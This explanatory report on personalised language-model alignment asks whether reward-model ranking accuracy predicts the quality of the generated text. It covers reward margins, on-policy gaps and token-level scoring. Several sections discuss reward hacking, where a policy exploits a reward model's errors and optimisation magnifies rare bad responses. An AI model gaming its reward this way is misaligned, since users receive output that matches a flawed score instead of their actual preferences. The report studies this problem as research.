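# Evaluating personalised language models: reward-model ranking accuracy and fidelity to what users write

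## What personalised alignment is and two ways of scoring it

Personalised alignment adapts a language model to the preferences of an individual user. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit chatbots such as ChatGPT to what people in general like. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. Further training then makes the language model, called the policy, more likely to generate responses with high scores. Ordinary RLHF uses a global reward model, which is the same for everybody and has no information about who made which choice. Personalised alignment usually replaces it with a reward model that depends on the user.

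Researchers mostly judge personalised alignment by how well the reward model predicts a user's choices between ready-made responses. A less common test compares what the policy generates with what the user wrote. This report is about how far the two tests agree.

### Why one reward model averages people away

Suppose Ana and Ben each want a summary of the same long forum post. Ana wants a single sentence and Ben wants a full paragraph. When both see the same two summaries, Ana chooses the short one and Ben chooses the long one. Each choice makes a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses similar test data, a set of Reddit summaries in which a majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones.

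Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and call the chosen and rejected responses y⁺ and y⁻. The model sets the probability of the choice at

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training looks for the rewards that minimise the loss

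L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

summed over all the pairs. If the two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability is one half and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the pair adds only 0.13. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13.

A global reward model is fitted to Ana's and Ben's choices together. Let d be the reward of the long summary minus that of the short one. Ben's choice adds −log σ(d) to the loss and Ana's adds −log σ(−d), and the sum is smallest at d = 0. The model therefore gives both summaries the same reward and predicts a 50% chance that each user will choose the long one, though neither user was in doubt. If two more users who share Ben's taste are added, the best fit moves to d = log 3, about 1.1, and the model predicts a 75% chance that any user will choose the long summary. That ranking is wrong for Ana, who chose the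 short one.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that for any pair of responses in the training data, an unrestricted global reward model fits a probability for each response equal to the share of annotators who chose it. The model therefore ranks the majority's choice higher for every user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, extend the analysis to many responses and show that the learned rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that here means a response's average probability of winning against the others. Each comparison records which response won but not how much the choice mattered. In their example, most users of an invented chatbot for college applicants come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income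 students. Training on the pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the information.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference data by cause and traced most of them to things like vague prompts and differences of taste in style. Averaging can remove annotators' careless mistakes, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for as random error, but it does not help with these disagreements. It does less harm where people broadly want the same thing, which Li and colleagues consider likely for factuality and safety.

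### From a user's choices to a personalised reward model

The remedy is to keep each choice attached to the person who made it. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, set out the pipeline that most of this research follows:

1. Collect preference pairs, each with an identifier for the user who made the choice.
2. Fit a reward model with two sets of parameters: θ, which all users share, and z, which belongs to a single user.
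3. Steer the policy with the resulting personalised reward.

For a new user, the system normally keeps θ fixed and estimates only z, using a handful of that user's pairs. Researchers hold out the remaining pairs for testing.

The shared part is needed because each person supplies so little data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write that aligning a model usually requires thousands of comparisons. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries, and had on average fewer than four training examples per user, so few that a reward model trained on them from scratch would mostly fit noise.

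The main methods differ in what they take a user to be.

- **LoRe** learns a small set of basic reward functions for everyone and represents a user as a set of weights on them, none negative and all adding up to one. If one function rewarded brevity and another detail, Ana might be (0.9, 0.1) and Ben (0.2, 0.8).
- **PReF**, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, also takes a weighted sum of shared reward functions. It finds a new user's weights with 10 to 20 questions, picking each time a pair of responses on which the current estimate is most uncertain.
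- **PAL** places a user at an ideal point in a space of possible responses and scores a response by how near it lies. The point is a mixture of a few prototypes common to all users. (A variant lets the ideal depend on the prompt.)
- **VPL**, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, uses an encoder, a network that turns a few of the user's choices into a probability distribution over a hidden vector. The reward model takes that vector as an extra input.
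- **P-DPO**, from Li and colleagues, has no separate reward model. It learns a vector for each user together with the policy itself, and trains the policy directly to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, divide the field into methods that personalise the reward model's inputs, such as VPL, and methods that personalise its parameters, such as LoRe. They argue that when a user has made only a few choices, input methods may have too little context to tell that user from another, and parameter methods overfit because they train from scratch on those choices. Their method looks for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to almost any user.

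### Ranking accuracy

The standard score for all these reward models is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. For a user k with n held-out pairs,

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[rₖ(x, y⁺) > rₖ(x, y⁻)],

where rₖ is the reward model fitted to that user and 1[·] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Here are five invented pairs for Ana.

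| Prompt | Reward of the response Ana chose | Reward of the response Ana rejected | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a forum post | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| Explain a tax form | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes |
| Suggest a recipe | −0.5 | −1.9 | yes |
| Draft a condolence note | 1.0 | 1.6 | no |
| Describe a film | 0.8 | −0.7 | yes |

The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Guessing would average 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order within each pair, so the tax form, with a margin of 0.1, counts as much as the forum post, with a margin of 1.7.

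The score is based on choices the user really made, takes very little computation, and can be repeated by anyone with the same data. Bose and colleagues also point to a practical obstacle to anything better, which is that the people behind an existing dataset are no longer available to judge newly generated responses. Researchers can only hold back some of a user's old choices for testing.

### How a reward model acts on a policy

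A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them, so it can change what the user reads only by influencing the policy. There are three common ways to do this.

Classic RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

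The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Training builds the reward into the policy's weights, which is a problem for personalisation. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) note in *ARGS* that developers have to run PPO again whenever the reward model changes. With personalised rewards, it changes with every user. Each run needs computing power, can be unstable, and produces another set of weights to store and load. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to keep even a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, for every user.

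The cost argument may be too strong when applied to adapters. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes a single network that produces a user's adapter directly from a profile or history, with no training for that user. Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes the user's hidden vector as an input, and P-DPO also serves all its users with one model. The argument is strongest against a naive use of PPO, which would require a separate reinforcement learning run for each person.

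Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy generates N complete responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

y* = the yᵢ among y₁, …, y_N with the largest rₖ(x, yᵢ).

Serving another user only requires swapping rₖ. But the method generates N responses for every one it delivers, and Rezk and colleagues rule it out for personalised text because of the delay. Scoring takes time too. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that scoring the candidates with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating them. They replaced it with a scorer of a few million parameters that uses the policy's internal states. Selection then takes very little computation, but the policy must still generate all N responses.

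Reward-guided decoding steps in earlier, while the response is still being written. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the procedure that Khanov and colleagues introduced, the system takes the k most probable tokens, has the reward model score the text so far with each of them added, and computes

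score(v) = log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · rₖ(x, text so far + v).

The method appends the token v with the highest score and repeats. The weight λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose Ana's summary could begin with "Overall", at log-probability −0.5 and reward 0.2, or with "Briefly", at −1.2 and 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.40 and −0.75, so the method chooses "Overall". With λ = 1.5, they are −0.20 and 0.15, so it chooses "Briefly". Khanov and colleagues found that a mild weight kept responses about as relevant to the prompt as ordinary decoding did, while a large one made them less relevant.

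Here too, a new user needs only a new rₖ, and the system generates one response instead of N. Rezk and colleagues consider this a key way to personalise at scale and use it in most of their experiments. However, the reward model has to score k candidates at every token, and *ARGS* used k = 10 in its main experiments. *Persona-judge* (2025) describes these repeated calls as a significant overhead.

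In-context learning doesn't use a reward model. The system puts examples from the user in the prompt before the new request, and the policy infers the pattern from them. Rezk and colleagues use past prompts with the responses the user chose and rejected, selected either at random or by similarity to the new prompt. This is an obvious baseline for the methods above because it uses the same preference pairs and requires no training.

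### Behavioural fidelity

Ranking accuracy measures only the reward model. It is the same whether the system then uses PPO, best-of-N or reward-guided decoding, or generates nothing at all. Rezk and colleagues argue that a paper proposing a personalised reward model should also show how it affects the generated text. They use two further scores. Policy accuracy measures how well the score used during generation ranks the same held-out pairs. The other score, which matters most here, evaluates new text.

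This is behavioural fidelity (Rezk and colleagues call it behavioural alignment), the average similarity between the policy's responses and what the user wrote for the same prompts. For a user with M test prompts x₁, …, x_M and the user's own texts y₁, …, y_M,

fidelity = (1/M) Σ S(G(xⱼ), yⱼ).

G is the whole generating system, including the policy and whatever steers it. S measures how similar two texts are. It could be ROUGE, which counts shared wording, or BERTScore, which compares meaning. If Ana has summarised three posts, and the system's summaries of the same posts have similarities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to hers, the system's fidelity is 0.5.

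This definition requires prompts that the user has personally answered, which the usual preference datasets lack. In PRISM and the Reddit summary data, language models wrote the responses and people only chose between them. Rezk and colleagues instead used researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers gave them.

Ranking accuracy measures whether a reward model can correctly order two existing responses. Behavioural fidelity tests the new text a policy generates, when it could have produced any of an enormous number of responses and the user sees only one. According to Rezk and colleagues, the field has largely assumed that better ranking leads to better generation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) treats a closely related assumption, that accuracy on a fixed benchmark carries over to best-of-N and PPO, as an open question.

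## Why a reward model can rank well and still guide badly

A reward model can rank nearly every held-out pair correctly and still guide a policy badly. Accuracy depends on which pairs the researchers test, and it doesn't measure the size of the rewards, how well the reward model scores unfinished text, or how likely the policy is to write a good response.

### Accuracy ignores margins

Suppose a policy is writing Ana's summary by reward-guided decoding. The two most probable next tokens are A, with log-probability −0.5, and B, with −1.5. Ana would be happier with B, and two reward models both give B the higher reward, the first by 0.2 and the second by 2.0. With λ = 1 and A's reward set to 0, the scores are:

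| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ahead by 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | A |
| B ahead by 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |

Both reward models rank the tokens correctly, but only the second changes what Ana reads. The gap in log-probability is 1, so B wins only when λ times the reward margin is greater than 1. The first reward model would need a λ above 5.

A developer could raise λ, but Khanov and colleagues found that this reduces relevance, and it also multiplies the wrong margins along with the right ones. The best λ may also differ between users. If Ana's rewards are typically 0.2 apart and Ben's 2.0, a system with a single λ personalises Ben's text and leaves Ana's almost unchanged, even if both reward models are equally accurate.

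Best-of-N avoids this problem, because even the smallest lead decides its choice. PPO doesn't avoid it.

### Small margins slow down training

PPO is a policy gradient method, so it learns from differences between the rewards of responses the policy itself has written. If those rewards are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this with reward variance, the variance of r(x, y) over responses y sampled from the policy. For a policy that writes two responses equally often, the reward variance is 0.01 if their rewards differ by 0.2, and 1 if they differ by 2.0.

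Let t be the training time the policy needs to raise its expected reward on a prompt by some fixed amount. The main theorem gives a minimum for it:

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. C depends on the size of the increase, the KL weight, the maximum length of a response and how strongly the policy's outputs react to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance from 1 to 0.01 makes this minimum about 4.6 times as long. The same bound applies to the true reward, meaning the user's real preferences, which the reward model only approximates. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink with it, so the gradient can't quickly recover.

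The bound does not depend on accuracy. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. The first ranks every pair correctly but gives almost the same reward to everything the policy is likely to write, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The second scores a single good response far above the rest and ranks nearly all the remaining pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, yet it trains the policy quickly, provided the policy already writes the good response reasonably often. This is an extreme case, but the general version of the theorem allows the two models to have almost any accuracies. High accuracy does not itself make a reward model bad for training, but at nearly every level of accuracy some models work well and others hardly work.

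A further theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose two responses are excellent, but one reward model gives a high reward only to the first and another only to the second. If a policy often writes the first response and almost never the second, the first reward model will train it quickly. The second will train it slowly, because it gives nearly everything the policy writes the same low reward. The result is reversed for a policy that often writes the second response and almost never the first. In Ana's case, a reward for one-sentence summaries could quickly train a policy that sometimes writes them, but would do little to train one that never does.

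Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, whose responses came from the policy, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same scale.

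| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model even raised it more than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only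 a handful of reward models, including one built to have low variance, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, because the policy raises its score by exploiting the model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

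A second experiment used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

These results are about how much a policy improves within a limited amount of training, so they don't apply directly to reward-guided decoding, which involves no training. The obvious remedy, multiplying all the rewards by a constant, also works differently in the two cases. In decoding, it is the same as raising λ. In policy-gradient training, it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the overall pattern.

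### Test pairs may not resemble what the policy writes

Of the five trained reward models in the table, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy (76.2%) had the lowest on-policy accuracy (58.7%). A developer choosing between them on a benchmark of ready-made responses would pick the one that was worst at ranking the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

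A gap like this can appear even if neither the reward model nor the user changes. Suppose Ana's reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the two summaries clearly differ in length, and 55% when they don't. If the lengths clearly differ in 80% of the test pairs, its accuracy on the test is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83%. But a single policy tends to write summaries of similar length. If the lengths clearly differ in only 10% of the policy's pairs, the reward model's accuracy across all of those pairs is 58.5%.

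Personalised datasets may well contain too many easy pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", GPT-4 correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user chooses GPT-4's answer. A reward model can rank that pair correctly without any information about the user. In best-of-N, by contrast, all the candidates come from the same policy and often differ only slightly in style or emphasis.

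### Optimisation magnifies rare errors

Even on-policy accuracy is an average over pairs, so it can be high despite a small group of serious errors. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are bad, and the reward model scores them above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. It then makes a mistake only when a pair contains exactly one bad response, which happens with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%. Its accuracy on random pairs is therefore about 96%.

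Best-of-N picks a bad response whenever at least one of the N candidates is bad. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98^N:

| N | Chance of picking a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

Regret is the loss from optimising the wrong reward. It is the expected value of the best available policy minus that of the policy obtained. If a bad response is worth 0 and any other is worth about 1, choosing a response at random has an expected value of 0.98. Best-of-64 with this reward model has an expected value of 0.27, so the user would be far better off without the reward model. With a perfect reward model, best-of-64 would have an expected value of almost exactly 1, so the regret is about 0.73 despite the 96% accuracy.

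PPO has the same weakness. If training could run to completion, its objective would have a known solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the ordinary responses all have rewards close to 0 and the bad ones have a reward of 2. With β = 1, the share of bad responses rises from 2% to 13%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 53%, and with β = 0.25 it is 98%. As Liu and colleagues explain, the KL penalty is there partly to stop the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But a heavier penalty also limits how much the correct part of the reward can improve the text.

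### Scoring unfinished text

Reward-guided decoding scores the text after every token, but most reward models are trained only on finished responses. This scoring assumes that the reward of a whole response can be split into contributions from its tokens, each available as soon as the token appears. Rezk and colleagues call this assumption token-wise factorisation and describe it as a known source of error when it fails.

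The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the rewards of the two complete responses, so a reward model can minimise it while giving any rewards to unfinished text, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. In their example, every fragment has a reward of 0 until the last token, which brings the full reward. Ana's two possible openings, "Overall" and "Briefly", would then both have a reward of 0, so the more probable "Overall" would win for every value of λ. The policy would write the whole summary except the last token as if there were no reward model, even though the reward model's ranking accuracy could be 100%.

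Measurements suggest that real reward models come close to this. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models on seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reward models ranked 84% to 94% of pairs correctly when they scored complete responses, but only 48% to 60% when they scored just the first half of each response. Part of that drop might be unavoidable, since a response can get better or worse in its second half. But when Nikulkov trained the largest model to predict the final reward at every token, its accuracy on half-responses rose from 60% to 89%, so the first halves already contained most of the information needed to rank the pairs.

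*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports evidence more favourable to ordinary reward models. On 50 prompts and with one reward model, the correlation between partial and final rewards rose steadily as the responses grew longer. This supports scoring large blocks near the end of a response. It gives less support for scoring the opening tokens, where the length of the response, one sentence or a paragraph, is determined.

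The best-known remedy is to build the reward out of tokens from the start. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define it as

r(x, y) = Σ log πᵣ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where πᵣ is a second language model and yₜ is the t-th token. They train πᵣ with the usual loss on pairs of complete responses. Since its probabilities must add up to one at every step, the rewards of whole responses now constrain the rewards of their parts. During generation, the probability of the next token is proportional to

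π(yₜ | …) · πᵣ(yₜ | …)^(1/β).

The base policy gives "Overall" a probability of 0.61 and "Briefly" 0.30 as Ana's opening word. If πᵣ gives them 0.1 and 0.4, and β = 1, the products are 0.061 and 0.12, so "Briefly" becomes about twice as likely as "Overall".

Xu and colleagues prove that every reward function has an equivalent in this form. For any reward function r, subtracting the logarithm of Σ exp r(x, y), summed over all responses y, gives the logarithm of a probability distribution. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a prompt, so it changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

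Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses to 300 prompts. It rated GenARM's response better than that of *ARGS*, the original method, in 65% of cases and worse in 26%. Against direct preference optimisation (DPO), the general method on which P-DPO builds, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%, while *ARGS* won 24% and lost 71%. They also found that *ARGS* often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

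GenARM's decoder is still an approximation because it picks each token without accounting for everything that could follow. *PoEM* (2026) tested a similar decoder and found that correcting for this barely changed the reward.

Other remedies change what a fragment's score represents. Rashid and colleagues train on the beginnings of responses and treat the start of a chosen response as preferred to the start of a rejected one. Nikulkov's fragment scores estimate the average final reward, while *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a fragment by its best possible completion. Suppose one opening leads equally often to summaries with rewards of 0 and 4, and another always leads to a reward of 3. Scoring by the average favours the second opening, while scoring by the best completion favours the first, which is worth choosing only if the decoder can then find the continuation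 with a reward of 4.

However, factorisation probably does not fully explain poor guidance. Rezk and colleagues included GenARM in their experiments on personalised alignment and found the same gap between ranking and generation.

### Favouring a response does not make it likely

Any particular response of more than a few words has a tiny probability. Suppose a policy gives the response Ana chose a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ and the one she rejected e⁻⁴⁵. The chosen response is 148 times as likely, so the pair counts as correct for policy accuracy. But the policy would generate that response only about once in 200 million billion attempts, so Ana will almost always read some third response that was not in the test.

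Training can widen the log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely. If their probabilities fall from e⁻⁴⁰ and e⁻⁴⁵ to e⁻⁵⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰, the margin doubles from 5 to 10, but the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that other researchers have seen DPO lower the probability of both responses. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse.

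Their own study concerns how often a trained policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. The starting policy is a large part of the reason. If a share α of raters prefer y⁺, perfect training by RLHF or DPO gives

π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) = π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

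With α = 0.75 and β = 1, training multiplies the ratio by 3. If the starting policy made the rejected response ten times as likely as the chosen one, the rejected response is still more than three times as likely after training. This is the same problem as with tokens A and B, but for whole responses. With β = 0.1 instead, training would multiply the ratio by about 59,000 and easily reverse the order.

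Real training falls well short of this ideal. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically give four well-known models accuracies of 73% to 98%, after correcting for length, but the actual figures were 53% or 54%. When they trained a Pythia model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly at its lowest validation loss. A pair's loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the starting policy favours the rejected response by 10 in log-probability, the loss has to fall to 0.31 before the order changes. If it favours it by 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007.

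Chen and colleagues also compared policy accuracy with the generated text's win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training, but as the policy moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They observed this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on a single dataset, so the win rate could start falling at a different point in other models. The result still suggests that policy accuracy, although more closely related to generation than reward-model accuracy is, is not a safe substitute for reading what the policy writes.

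### When high accuracy is enough

Accuracy gives its clearest guarantee in best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. If it orders every pair of candidates as the user would, its top candidate is also the user's. The ordering must be correct for all the responses the policy could write, and the user still gets only the best of N, so Ana won't get a one-sentence summary if the policy never writes one.

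Imperfect accuracy still gives a guarantee when N is small, but a weaker one than perfect accuracy gives. For best-of-2, the chance of picking the better response is the on-policy accuracy. For larger N, the chance of missing the best candidate is at most the error rate multiplied by the number of pairs of candidates, N(N − 1)/2. At 96% accuracy and N = 4, that limit is 24%. At N = 16 it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. At 80% accuracy, as with Ana's reward model in the earlier example, the limit is already above 100% at N = 4.

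PPO and reward-guided decoding need a reward model that ranks responses correctly and also gets the differences between their rewards right. Pairwise choices can in principle be used to learn these differences, since the Bradley-Terry model ties the probability of each choice to the difference in reward. A reward model that got every difference right would lead PPO to the intended policy, given enough training. Reward-guided decoding would also need suitable scores for partial responses.

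For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove only that if the starting policy already ranks a pair correctly and the loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the trained policy also ranks it correctly. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for all pairs in practice, and the result guarantees nothing about the generated text.

### What changes with few pairs per user

Personalised reward models are far from meeting these conditions, partly because each user supplies so little data. In Rezk and colleagues' experiments, new users averaged 14.5 preference pairs in PRISM, 49.2 in the dataset of paper titles and 100 in the Reddit summaries.

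With so few pairs, rare errors are easy to miss. If 2% of responses are of a kind that Ana's reward model wrongly scores highest, the chance that none of them appears in 14 random pairs is 57%, compared with under 2% for 100 pairs. Other users' choices can help correct an error in the shared parameters, but not an error about a taste specific to Ana.

Margins also become unreliable. Suppose Ana would choose the shorter of two summaries 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 9, or about 2.2. Over five such choices, there is a 59% chance that she picks the shorter one every time. If she does, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, so the margin depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large parameters. A margin of 0.2 gives the same accuracy as a margin of 20, but the decoded text may be completely different.

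A handful of pairs also covers few kinds of request, so the policy's response to a new prompt is more likely to be unlike anything in the test. More data from each user would help with these problems. It would not fix the scores of unfinished responses if training still used only finished ones, nor would it by itself make the policy likely to write what the user wants.

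## Experiments on general-purpose reward models

Without personalisation, it is easier to test whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. Researchers optimise the same starting policy against each of several reward models, score the resulting policies with a measure treated as ground truth, and check how closely those scores follow the reward models' accuracies. Two papers from 2024 take this approach and seem to reach different conclusions.

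### A reward model as the truth

People's true preferences aren't known for every text a policy might write, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the ground truth instead. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "golden" reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, giving 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is how often it ranks a pair of responses in the same order as the golden model, using pairs from RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark for reward models.

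For the policies, they measured how much of the possible improvement survives when the proxy replaces the golden reward:

share kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average golden reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* the policy optimised for the golden reward with the same settings. If J is 1 for π₀, 3 for π* and 2.5 for π, then π achieves 75% of π*'s gain over π₀, and the regret is the remaining 25%.

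The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the share kept was 0.75 with best-of-1280 and 0.61 with PPO and no KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, because reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce policies with very different regret. They also ranked the policies and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always ranked second would score 0.50.

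Random label errors are simpler than the errors of real reward models, so they also tested public reward models, using best-of-32 on the 80 questions in MT-Bench, with GPT-4o scoring the answers. As before, the correlation was positive, and reward models of similar accuracy led to noticeably different scores.

### People's votes as the truth

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare language models trained with different reward models. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The researchers then built preference pairs for each reward model, using its top-scoring response as the chosen one and a response of random rank as the rejected one. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO.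 They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, along with three models without this training for comparison. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

The best predictor of a policy's Arena score was its reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier pairs of responses from the same site (Pearson correlation 0.77). A reward model's scores also imply a ranking of the 20 language models that wrote those responses, but how well that ranking matched the voters' ranking was almost no help in predicting the policy's Arena score.

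A reward model's weakest domains were more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues put the model's scores for categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts on a common scale. Using a value near the bottom instead of the mean raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

Nine reward models are too few to support fine distinctions. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 could easily be chance. The researchers also compared many metrics and domains after collecting the votes, which inflates the best result. The policies' Arena scores were close together, ranging from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained starting policy.

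### Where the two studies really differ

Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiment has a headline Pearson correlation of 0.75, close to Frick and colleagues' 0.77. Both figures leave about 40% of the variation between policies unexplained. One paper stresses this unexplained variation, while the other stresses that the alternatives to accuracy did worse.

The two studies' results conflict on RewardBench. In the first study, accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated positively with the results, whereas in the second, higher RewardBench scores were associated with lower Arena scores. The studies differed in the range of reward models compared, the source of the test pairs and the strength of the optimisation, and later experiments suggest that all three matter.

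### Good reward models are hard to tell apart

Wen and colleagues used one reward model trained on clean labels and others trained on increasingly noisy labels. Frick and colleagues picked models near the top of the ranking because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark. In most of it, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 responses. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and were to standard tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results. The team deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate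 the responses, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward models had little to choose between.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

| Group | Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, strong | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| On-policy, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
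| Off-policy | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across the twelve on-policy reward models, these figures have a correlation of 0.88, but among the nine strong ones it is −0.26. The benchmark could help a developer reject the bad reward models but not choose among the good ones. Malik and colleagues had made some of the bad models deliberately, by training them on reversed preferences.

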